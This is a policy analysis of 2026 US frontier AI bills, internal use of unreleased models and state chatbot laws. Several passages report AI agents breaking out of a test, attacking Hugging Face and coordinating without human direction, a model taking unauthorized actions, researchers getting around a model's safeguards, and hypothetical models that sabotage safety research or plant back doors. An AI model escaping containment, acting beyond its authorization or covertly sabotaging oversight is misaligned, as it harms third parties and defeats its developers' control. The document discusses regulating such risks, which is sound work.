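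Some of the bills that followed the attack drew on older ideas. Two days is very little time to write a bill, and the FRONTIER Act came from the older and broader Great American AI Act. The idea of a kill switch was at least two years old, since California's vetoed SB 1047 had included one. The attack probably gave legislators a good moment to introduce proposals they already had, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for supporters of an oil spill law.

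#### Rising capabilities

Lawmakers might have turned to frontier AI in 2026 without any incident, because the models were becoming much more capable. Attention to frontier models was already rising before OpenAI's disclosure. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. Illinois enacted its frontier law on July 7, two weeks before the disclosure.

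But rising capabilities can't easily explain why the two House bills arrived on July 23 or why Hawley sent those questions to OpenAI. They also caused some of the visibility, because weaker models would not have reached Hugging Face and there would have been no incident to report. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", evidence that its agents could now get around technical controls and work together in ways no human had directed.

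#### The midterm elections

Elections give politicians a reason to introduce bills on what worries voters. Representative Bill Foster, who is leading with Lieu the push for a select committee, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters back home. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies.

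The elections probably led to more proposals but made them harder to pass, because Congress had so few working days left. They don't explain what the proposals were about. Lawmakers could have responded to voters' worries about AI with bills on jobs or electricity prices, which come up more often in polls than anything AI companies do internally. Their choice of kill switches and federal tests suggests that they were responding to the incidents and to Coxon's warning.

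If the midterms were the main cause of lawmakers' interest, it should have faded after November. The new caucus and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) are signs that it hasn't, but a month is too short to tell.

#### Lobbying by the companies

The companies themselves asked Congress to act. On September 9, two weeks after publishing its technical report on the attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now", according to LaCasse. Roll Call attributed lawmakers' concern in mid-September to "recent dire warnings from industry". Employees of several companies had also signed a letter about slowing the development of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the companies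 prefer the word "pacing", which is milder than "slowing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

Lobbying is the hardest of these causes to separate from visibility, because the companies both asked for a law and supplied most of the information. Without OpenAI's report, Congress would have known only what Hugging Face could work out from its own systems. Companies can also influence which problems lawmakers try to solve by choosing what to disclose. OpenAI had good reasons to want one national standard that it had helped to write, but it disclosed much more than a company would need to just to get one.

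Hugging Face, however, announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so the announcement was not a result of lobbying. It led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to search its records.

It also depended on the agents having attacked an outsider. If a model deliberately did poor safety research or hid a back door in its developer's code, nobody outside the company would be harmed at first, so no victim would report it. These are some of the main risks of internal use, and lawmakers would probably learn of such an incident only if the company or one of its employees chose to disclose it.

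## Do the federal proposals cover models that are never released?

Most of the serious federal proposals would cover internal use to some extent. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by requiring government tests before a company's own staff could use a new model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on reports, outside assessors and emergency orders, while the MONITOR Act would require approval only before release. Congress has passed none of them, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

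### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the day California's SB 53 became law. Their bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53.

The bill in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The company must then take part in the programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests, which can include code, training data and model weights. The fine for refusing is at least $1 million a day.

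But the bill bans only deployment. A company that doesn't cooperate may not "deploy" a system, which means releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". If Anthropic refused to cooperate and kept its unreleased Model 2 for its own staff, it would owe at least $365 million a year, but it could go on using the model.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition, lending a model to an outside tester might count as deployment, even though thousands of employees could use the model every day without triggering the ban. California's law, unlike the bill, doesn't treat a model as deployed when outsiders get access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

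The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, supports the bill but wants the programme to have information about systems in development too. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI expects that a later, permanent system of oversight would probably cover them. The concern may come from the bill's definition of an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a model partway through training doesn't qualify yet, but that argument wouldn't work for a model that staff already use.

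The programme would start within 90 days and end after seven years. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of "automated AI development capabilities". The bill therefore calls for studying automated AI research but doesn't limit it. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Three bills from late 2026

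By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three more detailed bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the bills share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally supported the revision so far.

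Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The table's column on FRONTIER comes from the July bill. The columns on SAFE and MONITOR mostly follow Hashim and colleagues, who don't give MONITOR's disclosure rules or start date.

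| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as deployment | Access outside the developer's custody | Access for third parties, unless mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Both internal and external deployment | Release triggers the need for approval |
| Before internal use | Nothing specific | The company reviews its own risk assessment | Government tests | No approval |
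| Before release | The company must be taking part in the federal programme | Public report on the model | Government tests | Federal approval |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | The company, with checks by licensed outside organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside organisations |
| What companies disclose | Code, data and weights, to the government on request | Frameworks and redacted assessments to the public; internal-use summaries to the government | Safety frameworks and incident reports | |
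| Power to halt a model | Ban on deployment only | Emergency orders on development, release or internal use | Block on release; emergency orders | Refusal of approval |
| Start | Within 90 days | After a year for frameworks and audits, later for outside assessments | Emergency orders almost at once; most rules after 18 months | |
| Status | In a Senate committee | Revised version of the July bill | Discussion draft | Introduced December 3 |

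MONITOR is the strictest of the three about products, because it would require a company to get a licence for each advanced model it released. But if only released models need a licence, Model 2 would not need one. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors could see how staff used unreleased models, even if that use required no approval.

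### What FRONTIER would require inside a company

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of its language from California's law and likewise requires a public report on a model only when the model is released. But it would close several of the gaps that the state laws leave around internal use.

The most obvious gap in the state laws is that they don't define "extensively". FRONTIER would make companies describe how they review their risk assessments for any decision about whether to use a model internally, so a company couldn't avoid the requirement by arguing that only one team had access. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise.

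FRONTIER would also count more events as incidents. In California, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. FRONTIER would require a report within 72 hours even without a death or injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and attacking Hugging Face would very likely qualify.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they were managing catastrophic risks well enough. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The assessors could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The House bill explicitly applies these duties to internal use as well as release.

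Assessors would report at least every six months. They would also have to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities or changes to a model had made their last conclusion wrong. The seven-day rule partly solves the problem Kwon and Casper raised about systems that change between fixed reporting dates, and it lets someone outside the company decide when a new report is needed. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report, so the public could learn something about the risks of a model that was never released.

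The assessors would judge a company's safeguards good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a model that staff use to develop AI, the company could count the value of every future product the model might help to build. That total would be very large and almost impossible to check.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge an order in court, but breaking one could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

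An order could apply only to certain purposes. For example, the Secretary might stop engineers from using a model to write training code but let the company's lawyers keep using it to read contracts. An order would usually also cover new versions made by training the same model further. But the danger would have to be mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so a model that only made AI research twice as fast would not qualify.

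Most of the rules on internal use would also exempt a laboratory that sells nothing, however much it spends on research. A company would have to send quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That revenue threshold is much lower than California's $500 million in one year.

In August one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Rules limited to internal use would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it began during testing.

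### What SAFE would add

SAFE is the only one of the three bills that would require a government test before a company uses a model internally. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal safety standards. In February 2026, the only check on Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff could use it was the company's own 24-hour review. If a rule like SAFE's had applied then, government evaluators would also have tested the model first.

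Unless the final text clearly defines when internal use begins, a company could keep calling a model "in testing" while employees used it for real work. A test before internal use also would not have stopped the break-ins of 2026, which happened during training and testing. Several of them began when evaluators were checking whether a model could attack computers, which requires letting it try.

SAFE's liability rules fit those incidents better because they would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe the rule, it doesn't depend on release, so Hugging Face could presumably have used it against OpenAI even though OpenAI never meant to sell the research model. Liability would do little about a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's safety research, because no outsider would have a claim.

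The bill would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require them to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call SAFE the first bill to address the subject directly.

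These powers would limit companies only if CAISI chose to use them. If its leaders thought automated research was safe, or worried more about falling behind China, companies could automate as much research as they liked.

### Objections to SAFE

Hashim and colleagues like the bill but think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. OpenAI wants to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, six months earlier. And if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their old pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as about three years did before.

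Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for outside assessors, and the largest companies would have to hire one within a year of the first licence. Even if the department issued that licence on the day the rules were due, a company could wait until about 18 months after the law passed to hire an assessor. This delay isn't unusual, because a new regulator has to hire staff and write standards before anyone can follow them. SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately and are a sensible way to cover the gap, but they would be for serious and immediate dangers.

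CAISI would also need enough people to test every model on time. Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, CAISI would evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. The institute also thought that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors.

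That argument favours SAFE's approach for releases, but testing internal models could be much more work. A company may release a few models a year while its staff try new versions every week. If every version needed a government test, research would slow down or the tests would have to be very quick. If only major versions needed one, somebody would have to decide which changes were major, and the company would know most about them.

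#### Openly published models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change it. An order to stop using such a model comes too late once thousands of people have copies. For example, FRONTIER's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but generally not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. Testing before release is therefore especially important for open models.

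Strict rules could also make companies less willing to publish weights. A developer can monitor customers who use its chatbot and cut off the dangerous ones, but it can't do this with people who download the model. If SAFE's liability rule covered whatever a downloaded model did after other people had modified it, few companies would want to take the risk. The rule would need to separate the developer's mistakes from the changes others made. This problem hardly arises for internal models, because the developer controls every copy unless someone steals one.

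#### Who should be able to stop a model

SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, Maloy. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy stresses that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". That is easier to justify to voters than requiring a test before a company's own engineers can use a model, so the provision on internal use may be one of the harder ones to keep.

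All three bills would let states pass stronger laws. This is a large change from June, when the draft that became FRONTIER included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, so it would have replaced much of what California, New York and Illinois require on internal use.

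### Narrower plans

#### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the reporting. The bill would let the government block a model's "release or use", so it would apply to internal models too. But the government could do this only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

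Stopping a model would also require a court order. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

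Outside evaluators would examine companies and their models periodically, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. FRONTIER is meant to prevent this through its licensing rules, but it would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

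Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER in some ways, including its provisions on automated AI research and on models that escape containment. But the draft would override the state frontier laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models. If AI research became much more automated in 2027, only Congress could tighten the rules.

A power to halt models can protect the public, but an administration could also use it to punish a company it disliked. That is a reasonable argument for making the government go to court first. Anthropic has been in open conflict with the government, which in June restricted foreigners' access to two of the company's models. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Department act first, then give the company an expedited administrative hearing and a right to go to court. That seems better than requiring a full court case before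 the government can act.

Anthropic said the draft contained policies it had publicly supported since June. After criticism from safety advocates, it said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

#### Two plans for disclosure

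A Senate proposal from September, sponsored by Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, would require certain AI companies to disclose more information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The FTC has mainly worked on protecting consumers and competition. It could punish a company for a false statement about an internal model, but it would need new expertise to judge the quality of a risk assessment.

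In October Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework for regulating automated research. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and let the federal government examine the practice more closely, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a requirement could apply long before a model was ready for release and would cover work that never led to a product.

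Disclosure of this kind could have given officials Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. That estimate was less reassuring than the company's public statement in August. Disclosure wouldn't slow anything down, but an agency such as CAISI couldn't sensibly decide whether to impose limits without it.

A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, takes a similar approach but gives the government more of the work. It would direct CAISI to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors were responding to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

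### Putting recursive self-improvement into law

Recursive self-improvement is hard to define in a way that a court could apply. The phrase suggests one system rewriting itself, but at AI companies one model writes code for training another, other models generate data and check the results, and people decide what to try next. If Anthropic used Model 2 to produce data for a different model, a company lawyer could say that Model 2 had improved the other model, not itself.

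A broad definition would instead cover too much. If any use of AI in developing AI counted, the definition would include a student who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a small model. The computing threshold would exclude the student, but every frontier company would still be covered all the time, and the definition wouldn't distinguish routine help from the cases that worry people.

Whether a word such as "autonomously" applies depends on how much of the work people still do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a similar word, defining superintelligence to include the capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could escape human control. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct the research. A company could keep one employee to approve each new plan and argue that none of the work was autonomous.

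SAFE avoids some of these difficulties by regulating things that CAISI could try to measure, but each has its own problem.

If CAISI limited a company's growth in capabilities to twice its earlier rate, Anthropic would be either well within the limit or far over it, depending on whose statistics the court accepted. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied that much with the method.

*Inputs.* Computing power is much easier to measure, but limiting it is an imprecise way to control the speed of research. Under the formula Kwa used, making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the speed of research with no extra computing power. CAISI would then have to cut the company's research computing by nearly 80% to restore the original speed. The formula is rough, but it suggests that freezing computing power alone wouldn't prevent a large acceleration.

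If an agent tests twenty variants of a training method overnight, CAISI could require a person to approve each test, approve the whole batch, or just read the results in the morning. Approving each test would slow the work a lot and might still achieve little, since a tired employee can approve all twenty within a minute. A better rule might require someone who understands the work to explain why the next batch is safe to run, and might let inspectors check a sample of the explanations.

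Congress could require disclosure first and let CAISI write definitions as it learns more. SAFE's delegated powers and the October framework would together make roughly this possible. But companies could automate most of their research before the agency works out what to measure.

### What the executive branch already does

The federal government has begun to review frontier models without waiting for Congress. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

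This practice has the same limit as a law that applies on release. A company has little reason to submit a model for review if it plans to use the model only internally, so the government might never examine a model like Model 2. If the company does release a model, the review could still come after weeks of internal use. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement.

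The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could go further. Trump and AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

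These commitments apply to companies rather than to particular releases, so an auditor could look at how staff use unreleased models. Whether auditors do so will depend on the January standards and on how much access each company gives them. If the standards cover internal use, outside auditors could begin work at all six companies about a year before the Illinois audits start, and well before most of SAFE's rules could take effect. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them by giving its auditor only a list of released products would not be breaking the law.

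## Do chatbot laws crowd out other AI rules, or does something else explain the gap?

Chatbot laws probably don't crowd out frontier AI laws. California, New York and several members of Congress have worked on both, and no frontier bill is known to have failed because legislators spent their time on a chatbot bill instead. Two other explanations fit the evidence better. Families have sued over harm to identifiable children, and the Trump administration has opposed state rules for AI developers while promising to leave child-safety laws alone.

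### Legislatures and sponsors that did both

The first states to regulate companion chatbots, California and New York, were also the first to regulate frontier models. California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, and its chatbot law, SB 243, two weeks apart in 2025. New York also passed both kinds of law that year, and the two states returned to both subjects in 2026. If chatbots used up lawmakers' capacity for AI, these states should have been slow to regulate frontier models.

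The legislatures in California and New York, though, meet for much of the year and have large staffs, so they can handle two AI bills at once. Crowding out is more likely in a state such as Utah, whose regular session lasts 45 days.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act on chatbots and the Risk Evaluation Act on advanced AI. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, while the Risk Evaluation Act stayed in the Commerce Committee, even though Hawley called it "pretty modest". The two senators may have used up their influence on chatbots, but the bills also went to different committees, and the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had other priorities. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes Cruz as a leader of the effort to override state AI laws.

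Cruz also co-sponsored a chatbot bill, the CHATBOT Act. Although he promoted it while leaving a frontier bill waiting as committee chair, it evidently didn't crowd out his interest in other AI legislation, since by September he was also negotiating a frontier safety bill.

### Bills that chatbots might have displaced

Utah's HB 286, a 2026 frontier AI bill written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan. It would also have required them to have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which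 then died in the Senate.

Chatbot rules didn't displace frontier AI rules here, because Fiefia had put both into one bill. The child protection plan may even have helped the bill through the House committee. Federal opposition is a much better explanation for the bill's failure.

The US House offers only weak evidence that chatbot laws crowd out other AI rules. It passed the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot rules, in June, and by mid-September it had not voted on the AI bills that committees approved over the summer. Floor time is scarce, but the KIDS Act had its vote before most of those bills were ready. Speaker Mike Johnson's faith in self-regulation would also be enough to delay a frontier bill.

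There is better evidence that weak chatbot laws may displace strong ones. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in six states that resembled Oregon's chatbot law but added exemptions for companies. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, feared that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. Critics quoted by Bloomberg Government similarly saw a California ballot initiative, backed by OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media, as a way to avoid stricter rules. California has since passed stricter rules.

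A legislator who has voted for a chatbot law might feel that they have already dealt with AI in general. Nobody has checked whether sponsors of successful chatbot bills become less likely to sponsor frontier AI bills afterward, but public voting and sponsorship records would make this fairly easy to study.

### Comparing the states

If chatbot laws crowd out frontier laws, states with a chatbot law should be less likely to have a frontier law. The table uses the list of 12 companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compiled.

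| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot law | 2 (California, New York) | 10 |
| No companion chatbot law | 1 (Illinois) | 37 |

Frontier laws are more common in states with a companion chatbot law (17%) than in states without one (3%), the opposite of what crowding out would produce.

Three frontier laws are far too few for a good test. If we assigned them to three of the 50 states at random, at least two would land in chatbot states about 14% of the time, and none would 43% of the time. Even no overlap at all would therefore have been poor evidence for crowding out.

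The result depends on how we count one state, Connecticut, which has a companion chatbot law but has adopted only the whistleblower protections from the frontier laws. If we count those protections as a fourth frontier law, three of the four are in states with chatbot laws, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

The states also differ in ways that affect both kinds of law. California has most of the leading AI companies and a legislature used to regulating technology, so it might pass both even if each made the other somewhat harder to pass.

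A better test would compare states where a chatbot bill became law in 2026 with states where one narrowly failed, such as Arizona, whose governor vetoed one. If legislators feel they have dealt with AI once they pass a chatbot law, the states that passed one should introduce fewer frontier bills in 2027. If chatbot bills compete with frontier bills for committee time, states like Arizona should introduce fewer, because their legislators still have a chatbot bill to pass. Researchers would need to decide in advance which kind of crowding out they were testing for.

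### Victims who can sue

Chatbot laws have mostly followed lawsuits, as we would expect if victims drive lawmaking. Washington State considered its chatbot bill in January 2026, the same month Character.AI and Google settled with families, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum also links the 2026 bills to several high-profile incidents. Representative Valerie Foushee cited recent tragedies when she introduced a federal chatbot bill in July. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* concludes that legislators were responding to litigation as much as to lobbying.

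This explanation differs from the claim about visibility. Lawmakers regulated hiring software that applicants never see, but they passed no companion chatbot law after the famous Bing conversation of 2023, which had no obvious victim.

Lawsuits also keep attention on a subject after the first news story. A family's lawyers can demand a company's internal documents, and each new filing or settlement gives legislators another reason to act. But if an AI model sabotages its developer's safety research, nobody outside the company has grounds to sue, at least at first. So we should expect few laws on internal use even if companies published everything about it.

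Lawmakers don't always need victims to act, however. SB 53 became law without any, and a researcher's resignation reportedly did more to prompt the Senate's safety talks in September 2026 than the attack on Hugging Face did.

### Laws built for products

Chatbots may also be easier to regulate because lawmakers can use familiar product law. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a template for legislators, compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that the state laws apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of whose model it runs on.

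Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps in rules on internal use to two assumptions that AI laws inherited from product law: that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, and that the risks come from use outside the company. Neither assumption holds when a company uses a model to help build its successor.

This explains the wording of laws better than their number. Business agents are products too, yet most chatbot laws exempt them. SB 53 also covers internal use, so legislators can depart from the tradition when they worry about a catastrophe.

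### Secrecy

Lawmakers may neglect internal use because companies keep it secret, often for legitimate commercial reasons. If so, we would expect lawmakers to respond when information comes out, and to ask for more before they restrict anything. Both have happened. Raw Story credits news of Anthropic's Mythos model with drawing Congress's attention to AI, and the three state frontier laws mainly require disclosure.

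But secrecy is one of the main reasons that internal use is hard to see, so it isn't a real alternative to the claim about visibility. It also doesn't explain why so few states have passed a frontier law, since a legislator in Ohio could copy the text of California's law without knowing anything about Anthropic's unreleased models.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Technology companies might steer legislators towards chatbot bills they find acceptable and away from rules on how they develop models. The part about chatbot bills is well supported. Transformer reports that Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Five of the six bills Transformer examined exempted chatbots built into another service, which could benefit Google and Meta. Some allowed only the state attorney general to sue.

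The companies don't all want the same rules for frontier models. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and later asked California to strengthen SB 53. Campaign money is divided too. Two AI super PACs, one linked to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI, spent a combined $1.3 million on Utah's congressional primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026).

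Lobbying therefore helps explain why chatbot laws have so many exemptions. It explains the shortage of frontier laws less well, and no evidence connects the campaign money to the number of state bills.

### Federal pressure that spares child safety

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, weeks before most state legislatures met. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband money. White House advisers must draft a federal law that would override state laws.

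The order bars the draft federal law from proposing to override "otherwise lawful" state protections for children. That exemption doesn't apply to the task force or to the broadband money, so the order would let the administration sue over a chatbot law that protects children.

The White House separately gave a broader assurance that it wouldn't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. In June, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money.

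Frontier laws look much more exposed. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. State frontier laws mainly require disclosure, so a cautious legislator had good reason to choose a chatbot bill instead.

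Several later proposals made the same distinction:

- In June 2026 the White House offered Congress a trade, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Congress would block state AI laws, and in return the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people.
- The July version of the federal frontier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override the main duties in the state frontier laws. States could still protect minors from AI, including through age verification and parental controls.

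Other proposals fit this pattern less well. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in force.

The June offer comes closer to crowding out than anything in the state legislatures. If Congress had accepted it, state AI rules, possibly including those on frontier models, would have been removed in exchange for child safety measures. Concern about children would then have helped weaken the regulation of frontier AI, though not because chatbots took time away from it.

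Federal pressure could explain much of the state record. Four of the 12 states with companion chatbot laws in the table above (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) are under full Republican control. No state under full Republican control has a frontier law, and Utah's attempt to pass one failed after the White House intervened. But Republican states had no frontier laws before the order either, and Illinois passed its frontier bill almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Federal pressure probably helped keep frontier laws rare in Republican states, while the lawsuits do more to explain why chatbot laws suddenly became common.

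The 2027 sessions should help separate these causes. If a lack of publicity held back frontier bills, the incidents of 2026 should lead to more of them in both Republican and Democratic states. If they increase only in Democratic states, federal pressure becomes the more likely explanation. Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposed the White House on AI, will be a useful case. He beat a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, so his opposition evidently didn't ruin his career.

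### Is the emphasis on chatbots justified?

There is a good case for regulating chatbots first. Courts are already hearing claims over the deaths and injuries of teenagers, and legislators can require safeguards that address those claims directly. Most of the harm people fear from internal use hasn't happened, and METR judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low as of July. It would be strange for state legislators to put off responding to existing harm until they had dealt with hypothetical harm.

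But the hypothetical harm from internal use could be extremely large. Suppose a chatbot law prevents five deaths a year. A law on internal use would prevent as many deaths on average if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 200,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why waiting for the first disaster could be a terrible policy.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure a change of one in 200,000. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, including ones that do nothing. A more convincing reason not to wait is that a model used internally could leave back doors in code or quietly weaken safety research without causing visible harm until much later. Lawmakers who wait for a clear warning might get it too late to write a law.

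Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said the issues raised by the incidents of 2026 had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks", and called for mandatory incident reporting. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky internal uses as well as public releases.

If chatbot laws don't crowd out frontier laws, legislators can respond both to families grieving deaths linked to chatbots and to the risk of a possible disaster. It is then reasonable for them to emphasize chatbots, but that doesn't excuse having no rules on internal use, especially when reporting rules would affect only a handful of very rich companies.

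### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a way to write such rules without tying them to a model's release. The rules would apply to a company because of its size or activities, not because it trained a particular model or because someone used AI in a particular way. As an example, the paper suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

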